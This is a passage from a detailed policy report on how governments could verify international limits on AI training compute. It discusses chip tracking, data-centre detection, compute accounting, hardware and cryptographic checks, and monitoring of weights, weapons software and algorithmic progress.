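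The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Uncertainty this wide would be a serious problem under a treaty, because governments could hardly agree on how to respond if they didn't know whether 10,000 or 300,000 chips were missing.

An AI agreement might do better, because the United States put little effort into enforcing its export controls. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces the controls, had about $55 million a year for enforcement. CNAS also says that earlier smuggling of American technology to China rarely led to criminal or civil penalties, so c in the deterrence condition was low as well as p. There has been some enforcement abroad. In early 2025, Singapore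 arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million.

CNAS recommends that exporters notify the bureau whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes hands, which would create much of the ownership record that a treaty body would need. It also recommends rewarding informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission already does by paying whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Epoch AI's figures on smuggled HBM suggest that customs officers would have to track components as well as finished processors.

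### Checking where a chip is

A chip could help to prove its own location. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, and in practice closer, because signals travel more slowly in optical fibre. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. Using servers in several places narrows down where the chip could be.

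CNAS wants chip designers to provide location verification in software. American officials could then require foreign buyers to prove from time to time that their chips were not in China. The check would not require a site visit, and it might reveal only a chip's general location, which would make it easier for owners to accept.

The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another device in the right place could then reply in place of the missing chip. Scher and Thiergart identify this as the main security problem. Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips could withstand a determined government. They cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies. If a flaw in H100s could not be fixed, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors will notice if a chip stops replying, but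 they still have to find it, and it may have broken.

Locating a chip to within an area hundreds of kilometres across is precise enough for export controls, which mostly depend on which country the chip is in. It would not be enough for an agreement that included China, because someone could move a chip from a declared data centre to a secret one in the same province without the chip failing the location test. To detect such a move, inspectors would need to visit the declared site or keep tamper-evident cameras there.

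Governments already have reasons to want such checks, because some existing rules depend on knowing where a chip ends up. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that regulators require Chinese customers who order Nvidia's H200 chips to use them only inside China, while Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

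### Recognising a data centre from above

The most useful evidence on searching for buildings comes from Epoch AI, which surveys AI data centres with commercial satellite images and public records. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features in combination distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually with visible fans
- rows of backup generators
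- an electrical substation nearby.

Free, low-resolution images are good enough to show when builders clear the land and put up roofs. Counting the fans takes images with a resolution of about 30 cm per pixel. Analysts then estimate the power available to the computers:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. After allowing for heat from lighting and power supplies, analysts can use the cooling capacity to estimate the power used by the computing equipment. From that power and the likely type of chip, they can then estimate how many chips the building holds.

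Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 100 MW would usually have between about 70 and 140 MW. The analysts checked the model partly against data they had used to fit it, so the error may be larger at unfamiliar sites. They once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1,500 MW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin that was far too small to use that much power.

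The method also works in China, at least for a site that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and data on chip supply to put a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. In an August 2026 image, some cooling fans had the coloured smears that moving objects leave in satellite pictures, which Epoch AI took as a sign that the building was in use. The site has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

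The survey began in November 2025 with 13 large American sites (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world's total AI compute precisely.

The chance of detecting a secret data centre could be higher or lower than 46%. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so a government that searched systematically should find more. However, almost nobody in the survey was hiding. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media before it turns to satellite images. When analysts looked for Amazon's data centres in Mississippi, for example, a newspaper had already named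 the county. A covert project would try to keep such information from becoming public.

Comparing the two routes may be more valuable than using either alone. Epoch AI calculates its coverage by dividing the compute it has located by the amount that companies have sold. This leaves between 21% and 70% of the compute sold unaccounted for, nearly all of it probably in ordinary data centres that the survey has not reached. If an agreement required owners to declare their sites, this share should shrink towards zero, and whatever was left would be the amount inspectors still had to find.

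Other governments would also need to be able to repeat the analysis, or they would have to trust one country's findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its general method but does not explain in detail how to interpret the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a competing model but sells it privately.

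### Heat, electricity and paper trails

Infrared sensors can detect the heat that chips give off even when a building looks like something else. Wasil and colleagues think this heat is hard to mask, though a violator might put the site underground or release the heat into a large body of water. Some undisguised data centres are also hard to assess. The standard Amazon design has no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power.

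Electricity demand would reveal a very large site, as it should have at Tarmiya in Iraq, but smaller sites are hard to distinguish from other electricity users. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW, and any of these could host such a cluster. The number of operations chips perform per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so in three years the same computing power might need only 1.5 MW.

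A cluster of this size would seriously violate the MIRI draft. At half its top speed, it would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five days. Epoch AI says its survey probably misses many data centres below 100 MW. If governments set limits as strict as MIRI's, they would therefore be relying on satellites to find much smaller sites than satellites now find well.

Procurement records can help find smaller sites. A data centre needs transformers, cooling units, generators and network equipment as well as chips, and each supplier keeps accounts. In the United States, builders also have to apply for permits, and an air-quality permit often lists every backup generator. Getting these records requires the cooperation of banks, suppliers or local officials. A government running its own secret project could keep permits off the public record and buy through front companies, so foreign suppliers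 would be a better source in that case.

### Insiders and inspectors

For these reasons, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, supplier records and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements. They put more trust in the chain of custody for chips, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They found a plausible counter to every way they thought of to evade these methods, but thought a capable state could clearly get around satellite images. These judgments come from expert interviews and analysis, and nobody has tested them in practice.

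Hundreds of people work on a leading AI model. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Hiding a data centre can also increase the number of people who know about it. For example, a state that put one underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build it.

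It is much less certain how many of these people would talk. A government could choose a small, loyal staff and watch them closely, and it might need fewer people as AI does more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, so that employees can report a violation without having to make a dangerous first contact. This would require the suspected government's consent and would cover only employees the inspectors knew about.

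Inspections are most useful at known sites. Baker and colleagues distinguish hidden clusters inside known data centres from hidden clusters that stand alone. Iraq posed the first kind of problem at Tuwaitha, where it hid nuclear work inside a known site. The IAEA now checks a plant's design during construction for secret rooms or pipes, and inspectors could check data centres the same way.

To find a standalone cluster, inspectors need a lead and then the right to follow it up. Even a rule that opened every data centre above 5 MW to inspection would cause problems, because Scher and Thiergart expect some of those sites to run classified government networks. Inspectors might only need to check whether a room contained AI chips, but the host would still have to let them in.

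### Training spread over many small sites

Developers prefer to train a large model in one place because the chips exchange data constantly. In distributed training, each site can train its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine what they have learned. Researchers have found ways to combine the results less often, which reduces the traffic between sites. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, but it connected them with a very fast private network.

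Scher and Thiergart give the example of a project that divides 100,000 H100s equally among 20 sites. A single site with all the chips would need about 120 MW and would be hard to overlook, whereas each of the 20 would have 5,000 chips and need 6 MW. Scher and Thiergart suppose that the split might add 30% to the cost, which a government determined to cheat could afford. The 30% is an illustration, and they call their reading of the research cursory, so the true increase could be higher, especially if the connections between sites are slow or closely watched.

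Splitting a project also creates more sites that others could discover. If each of 20 small sites had a 4.5% chance of being found, and the discoveries were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be 60%. If the single large site also had a 60% chance of being found, splitting would help the violator avoid discovery only if the chance for each small site were below 4.5%. In reality, the discoveries would not be independent. One defector from the ministry in charge might expose all 20 sites, while a satellite analyst who found one might mistake it for an ordinary small data centre.

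Spreading a secret project across many sites hinders chip tracking less, because inspectors can notice that chips are missing without knowing where they went. If 100,000 chips were missing from a declared stock of 15 million, a random sample of about 450 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips. But a project could assemble its chips from many small purchases, so the register would have to cover universities and small companies as well as the large cloud providers.

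Even a complete register of AI chips would fail if developers learned to train advanced models on ordinary gaming hardware, which is in millions of homes. Monitoring that hardware would intrude on many people's privacy. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence services would notice an attempt to pool so many consumer machines, and Baker and colleagues think such a network would need too many accomplices to stay secret.

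## Checking what declared data centres are used for

Most of the chips covered by an AI agreement would probably be in declared data centres. Inspectors would still have to check that none of those chips was running prohibited work, a task known as chip-use verification. Otherwise, an owner could hide a project inside a declared site, as Iraq did at its Tuwaitha nuclear complex.

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that declared work is what the owner claims and that known chips are not also doing something else. Inspectors cannot confirm the second from records alone, because an owner can hand over records that look complete but leave out some of the work.

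### One training run, step by step

Suppose a company wants to train a model on 1,000 H100s for 300 hours. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud providers could use to audit their customers:

compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

At half the chips' top speed, the run would use 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 1,080,000 × 1,000 = 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The MIRI draft would allow a run of that size only with approval and monitoring.

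The company first declares the code, training data, chips and dates of a training run. It can keep the files themselves and give inspectors only hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from the files. Anyone who has a file can repeat the calculation, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The company also gives inspectors hashes of its checkpoints, the copies of the model weights that it saves at regular intervals. This commits the company to one account of the run without revealing any secrets.

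Inspectors also need a record that the company did not write. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, proposes network taps, simple devices on the data centre's cables that hash all the traffic going in and out. An optical splitter sends the same stream of hashes to the inspectors and the owner. The owner can recalculate the hashes to check that the tap is sending nothing else.

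Next, the inspectors pick some intervals of the run at random. In a sealed room at its own site, the company must provide the original data for those intervals, which must match the earlier hashes. A checker then starts from one checkpoint, repeats the declared training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. In Cankaya's design, each side repeats the work on computers it trusts, and no result leaves the room unless the two sets of computers agree.

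As with samples of chips, a small sample catches large falsifications but can easily miss small ones. If 50 of the run's 1,000 intervals were false, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one was false, the chance would be 6%. *OVIG* (2026) describes a system for re-running parts of a training run. The system needed less computing as the sample shrank, but the paper found that the sample could not be made arbitrarily small. The system also requires a deposit from whoever does the training. This fits the deterrence condition, under which a lower chance of detection requires a larger loss. The paper measured the computing needed on a gaming graphics card, so its figures are a poor guide to a run on thousands of specialised chips.

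A check can fail for innocent reasons, such as two chips rounding the same calculation slightly differently or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. Cankaya would treat missing data as a failure, but a mismatched result would only start an investigation. Inspectors could not accept every excuse, because a cheater could always blame the equipment, but the agreement would soon collapse if they called every fault a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses. Inspectors would ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of the cluster. Governments would impose partial penalties only after these steps.

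### Compute accounting

Re-running the declared work does not reveal what the other chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, which puts an upper bound on what those chips could have done. The owner keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify the register, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours (one chip available for one hour) remain for a violation.

Suppose the training run above took place in a data centre with 10,000 H100s. Over 30 days, the site can supply 7.2 million chip-hours. The last column of the table shows how much training the same hours would allow at half the chips' top speed.

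| Declared use | Chip-hours | Possible training, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 5,900,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Approved training run | 300,000 | 5.4 × 10²³ |
| Repairs and idle time | 800,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Unexplained | 200,000 | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Total | 7,200,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

A prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 556,000 chip-hours. Only 200,000 hours are unexplained, so inspectors could rule out such a run for that month if the other entries were true.

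That condition is hard to meet. The 800,000 hours of repairs and idle time would be more than enough for a prohibited run, so inspectors have to confirm that idle chips were in fact idle. If the company overstated its work for customers by 10%, it would free another 590,000 hours, which would also be enough. Three months like this one would leave 600,000 unexplained hours, and a violator could spread a run over all three months.

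The size of the site also matters. The unexplained share in the example is 2.8%, which in a data centre with 100,000 chips would allow 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, more than three times the limit. Baker and colleagues therefore think that measuring chips from outside works best where a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm. As algorithms improve, smaller amounts will become harmful.

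Baker and colleagues list signs that chips are doing hidden work. The declared work might run more slowly than it should, the chips might use more power than that work needs, or their electrical behaviour might not match it. An owner could also divide a project among several sites or cloud companies so that each part looked permissible. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect this, though they would probably have to share customer information because each would see only its own part of the project.

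### Six ways to check the chips

Inspectors could check the entries in these accounts in several ways, or avoid the problem by having the owner switch the chips off.

| Method | Readiness in 2026 | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | Usable now | Everything the chips would have produced | The owner can switch them on again |
| On-site inspectors | Usable now | Skilled labour | Inspectors cannot see what a chip is computing |
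| Off-chip sensors | Laboratory tests | Up to one sensor per chip | They show the type of work only indirectly |
| Network monitoring | Designs that use mostly existing parts | Taps, guards and a secure place for checks | Taps at the site's edge miss work inside |
| On-chip mechanisms | Limited versions in some chips | Possibly replacing the chips | A capable state could probably break them |
| Cryptographic proof | Research systems | Heavy computation for long training runs | It covers only the work the owner declares |

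**Switching chips off** is the easiest option to verify. Inspectors could disconnect the power and seal the racks without seeing any code or data. But 10,000 H100s cost about $300 million, so if they lasted five years, each idle month would waste about $5 million of hardware, before counting lost revenue. The MIRI draft is meant to preserve safe uses of AI, so this method could hardly be used for every chip. It would be better suited to surplus chips or a short pause during an investigation.

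*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates **on-site inspections** as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can count chips, trace cables, install cameras and question staff, but they cannot tell by looking at a running server whether it is training a model. The most thorough audits would combine surprise visits with continuous monitoring and destructive tests of sample hardware. The paper cites an assessment that such audits are not yet feasible.

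**Off-chip sensors** could fill some of that gap by measuring the electricity chips use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson then fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted activity (running a model or sitting idle) to flag anything that looked different.

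The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. When Kimpson ran it continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A conventional classifier, which learns from examples of training, also caught all 188, but Kimpson's method would not require inspectors to predict how an owner might cheat. In two earlier studies that he cites, classifiers identified 97–98% of ordinary cases correctly, but one caught only 43% of one unfamiliar kind of disguised training.

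These results are impressive for one chip running a very small model, but a large data centre would be much harder to monitor. If each of 100,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. That rate is based on one false alarm, which is too few for a good estimate, and inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips raised alarms together. Even so, a much lower rate would still be a burden. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an owner who adapted to it.

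The recordings of permitted work are another weak point. If the recordings left out a permitted activity, the detector would usually raise constant false alarms, and inspectors would notice. But if the owner secretly ran training during the recording, the detector could learn to accept it and raise no alarm. In one test, contaminating about 5% of one set of recordings was enough to hide a disguised run completely. The detector still caught ordinary training, so a simple test of the equipment would not have exposed the fault. Inspectors would therefore need close control of the chips while making the recordings.

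The cost depends on how precise the accounts must be. Baker and colleagues think narrow margins of error might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

**Network monitoring** can reveal more than electricity use, because the traffic contains the questions put to a model and its answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that covers every link between a data centre and the outside world. The tap would make it hard to move the results of secret work out of the building, but would not directly prevent the work. Taps between the chips would reveal more. According to Baker and colleagues, the most complete version would require engineers to redesign some of the most advanced networking hardware.

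Inspectors could also limit the traffic between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Text answers are small enough to pass through a slow connection, but the data that chips exchange during a large training run is not. The groups could then serve customers but could hardly train a model together. This would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But it would not be enough to enforce the MIRI limit, because a single group of 128 H100s at half speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months.

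Cankaya wants the whole system of taps and checks to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the 10,000 chips in the example, those limits would be $30 million and $3 million. Nobody has yet shown that a full system could meet these targets.

**On-chip mechanisms** could in principle show most precisely what a data centre is used for, because each chip would sign a record of the work it did. Some chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it for confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic.

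Today's chips are not ready to be used for verification between rivals, partly because of the security flaws that also weaken location checks. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the H100 has no built-in sealed log, and that whoever controls the server can reset or forge its activity counters. Each government would also have to trust chips that its rival might have designed or made. For these reasons, Baker and colleagues consider off-chip devices a better way to adapt existing hardware.

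**Cryptographic proof** would reduce the need to trust equipment. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) groups existing systems by what they prove. Some prove that a particular model produced an answer, others that each step of a training run followed the declared method, and others only that the training had a certain property.

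*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving every step of training is much harder than proving a model's answer, because training takes far more computation and each step depends on the ones before it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of this work by certifying only the outcome. It produces a proof in 41–59 seconds, and an auditor can check it in less than half a second. The time does not grow with the length of the training run. Because the proof does not cover the steps that used the compute, it would be of little use for enforcing a cap on training compute.

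Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more optimistic about proving the training itself. They point out that limits on training compute now depend on companies' own reports. But even a perfect proof of one run would not show what the rest of the data centre was used for. In the example, it would confirm the 300,000 chip-hours of approved training, but inspectors would still have to account for the other 6.9 million.

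### Designs for states that distrust each other

Several of these methods need a secure place to analyse the evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes installing purpose-built monitoring hardware in each country's data centres and setting up a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Computers in this separate centre would analyse the confidential evidence and release only the agreed findings.

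Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem difficult. They assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules cover secret military and intelligence work. Their judgments for four kinds of agreement are:

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared AI project | Yes | Yes |
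| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term. They think states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do it very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. The two views are compatible, since a government can prove a good deal now by letting inspectors into its data centres, but will have to wait for better equipment if it wants to protect military secrets.

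The verified data centre may be the hardest part to build. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Cankaya advises researchers to give up trying to build advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. He writes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build such shared electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He proposes instead that each side use its own computers and compare the results. Both sides would then have to inspect only simple parts, such as optical splitters and one-way cables.

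Shih and colleagues, in their November 2026 paper on verification between the United States and China, discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as approaches that could complement one another. Inspectors and auditors fit most naturally into the first, zero-knowledge proofs into the second, and taps, sensors and secure chips into the third. Combining them makes sense because a flaw in a sensor would not help a company fool its own staff or an auditor. Shih and colleagues also want both countries to be able to trust research on verification methods. This might help with the equipment problem, since engineers from both sides could look for flaws before anyone had to rely on the equipment.

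### Auditing how companies divide their compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a different kind of limit, which would let companies keep all their chips but require them to devote less of their compute to making AI more capable. In one example, this work takes 66% of a company's compute without the limit and 20% with it, while the share that serves customers rises to 51%.

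Each company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, when it ran, and which type of chip, model and data it used. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities. The company would also estimate how much compute was idle. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities. A third-party auditor would verify the report.

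Dean and Larsen judge this baseline too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They especially worry about research on outside computers that the log does not cover, and about capabilities work that a company describes as something else. Neither requires an outright lie, and the boundary between capabilities and safety research is vague enough that a company could call capabilities work safety research and believe it. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or employees might deceive the executives.

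With additional measures, they argue, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under this pressure. The figure is a forecast rather than a trial result. If the 6% is a share of total compute, auditors could easily tell whether a company had cut its capabilities work from 66% to 20%. But a company with a 20% allowance could really be using 26%, nearly a third more than the rules permit.

The same error would be far too large for a strict cap on training. For a company with a million H100s, 6% would be 60,000 chips. At half speed, those chips could reach the MIRI draft's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours. Audits like these are better suited to slowing companies down than to proving that nobody has exceeded a fixed limit. The AI Futures Project, which recommends limits on compute allocation in *How to pace the US frontier*, wants any domestic scheme to become international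 as early as feasible. Auditors of an international scheme would have to withstand pressure from governments as well as companies.

### Three inspections or seven

Every method that gives inspectors more information can also expose secrets. Governments faced this problem in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and those visits could also serve as cover for spying. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, rather than seismology.

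Science could not settle the matter. If, for example, one of 50 ambiguous tremors in a year was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. Good seismologists would have improved on random selection, but neither side's number of inspections would have guaranteed finding the test. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the text of the treaty. The ban they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

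Daley thinks AI negotiators could get stuck in the same way. His central claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. For example, better analysis of monitoring data would help inspectors detect violations, but also let them infer more about a rival's secrets. The rival might then restrict the data, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use the added uncertainty to demand more inspections.

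Some of the methods above support his view. Network taps between chips are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner shares the key, and either could make the data easier to steal. Chips that refuse to run prohibited work would solve much of the problem of hidden data centres, but whoever controlled that restriction could use it to sabotage a rival. Kimpson's sensors can monitor a chip without access to its code or data, but inspectors would first need access to the chip to record it doing permitted work.

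Daley is right that an improvement in verification can create a new problem, but it does not have to. When a company gives inspectors hashes and lets them re-run a sample of its work in a sealed room, they can check more of that work without learning much more about it. Zero-knowledge proofs would do the same while revealing even less. The negotiators of 1963 had no way to let inspectors confirm more without also letting them see more.

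In Cankaya's design, a dishonest device could still leak one bit of information each time it deliberately produced a fault. Thousands of faults could add up to a valuable secret, so the two governments would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before starting an investigation.

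## Monitoring software, algorithms and researchers

Inspectors could account for every AI chip in the world and still miss a violation that consisted only of software. Anyone who has a program can copy it in minutes and carry it in a pocket. Code for a forbidden experiment looks much like code for a permitted one, and its owner can change it as soon as the inspectors leave. Biopreparat's civilian cover made it similarly hard to prove what the Soviet institutes were for.

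Model weights, military software and algorithmic ideas pose different monitoring problems. Weights are files that a company or government can try to secure. Inspectors can examine the software in a weapon, but only as it stands on the day of the visit. An idea for a better algorithm may exist only in a researcher's head.

### Model weights

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B consists of about 120 billion numbers, called weights. At one byte each, they would take up about 120 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. An inventory can reveal a stolen chip, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so accounts like those the IAEA keeps for plutonium could not reveal the theft.

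Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many such models are public. The MIRI draft would let people keep using these models but prohibit training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. This limit is easier to evade than the one on new models. The 16 H100s that anyone may keep unmonitored, running 16-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would reach 10²³ FLOP in about five months, a tenth of the time they would need for 10²⁴. In the faster 8-bit arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume, it would take about ten weeks.

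For weights that are still private, Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep them inside one data centre, which inspectors would watch closely. This fails if a copy has already left. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) doubts that AI companies' security could withstand a well-resourced government. He also considers chips that run only approved models, but notes that similar locks on films and software have a poor record.

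### The software in weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention in those steps. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that they are defined by what they do rather than how they look. This is a serious obstacle for inspectors.

A drone's software might find possible targets and show them to a distant operator. The drone would attack only after the operator approved. An update that removed the approval step would make the drone autonomous without changing its camera, processor or explosive. An army could install the update after an inspection, or keep both versions and load the permitted one before each inspection.

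Hashes would help a little, because inspectors could record the hash of the approved software and later compare it with the hash of the software on the drone. But they would have to repeat the comparison on thousands of weapons, some of them in combat, and a drone with altered software might report the old hash. Battlefield evidence may not be conclusive either, because public information often does not show how far a human took part in an attack. Limits on training compute would cover few of these weapons, because some do not use AI at all and those that do could probably rely on models far smaller than those the MIRI draft restricts.

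*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends work on precise definitions of prohibited capabilities, tamper-resistant safeguards, and systems for monitoring how armed forces use compute. Monitoring would support limits on military compute only if research first confirmed that such limits reduce the risks. The paper treats human oversight as critical until governments accept common definitions. Harack and colleagues forecast that verification of AI-enabled weapons would still be "limited" after five years of serious effort, which seems realistic.

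Governments have not yet agreed on rules for inspectors to check. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. But according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

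Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty. Support is wider in the UN General Assembly, where 163 states backed a committee resolution in October calling for negotiations.

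The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would also prohibit weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. These distinctions are sensible for a law about the conduct of war, but they concern how a weapon behaves. An inspector could test whether it behaves predictably only with the software installed at the time.

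### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

New algorithms would undermine an agreement more gradually, by getting more capability from each operation that a training limit counts. The MIRI draft assumes that efficiency triples each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which efficiency improved by a factor of roughly two to six a year.

The table shows how long, across this range, a cluster of 16 H100s running at half speed in 16-bit arithmetic would need to match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. With 8-bit arithmetic, every time would be half as long.

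| Algorithms available | Efficiency doubles yearly | Triples yearly | Grows sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Two years from now | 1 year | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| Four years from now | 3 months | 18 days | 1 day |

Training the same model would take less than 10²² FLOP, and so require no approval under the draft, after 6.6 years at the slowest rate and 2.6 years at the fastest. If the treaty body lowered its limits to keep up, inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) criticises earlier proposals for not assessing at what point verification stops being feasible as violations need less compute.

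The rate of improvement is very uncertain, and existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 standard tests on one scale to compare models from different years. Their estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

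Small clusters may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. Developers replaced an older network design with the transformer, and later found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. This finding rests partly on extrapolation, but if it is right, a cap on the size of training runs would itself slow efficiency gains, and a cluster of 16 chips would take longer to become dangerous.

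### How much compute new ideas have needed

Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so limits on chips might slow algorithmic progress without any ban on research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this idea on 36 past innovations in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Developers had used each of them in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and recorded the capacity of the hardware.

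Developing the transformer took very little computing power. Its inventors used one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. All their experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/250 of the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval.

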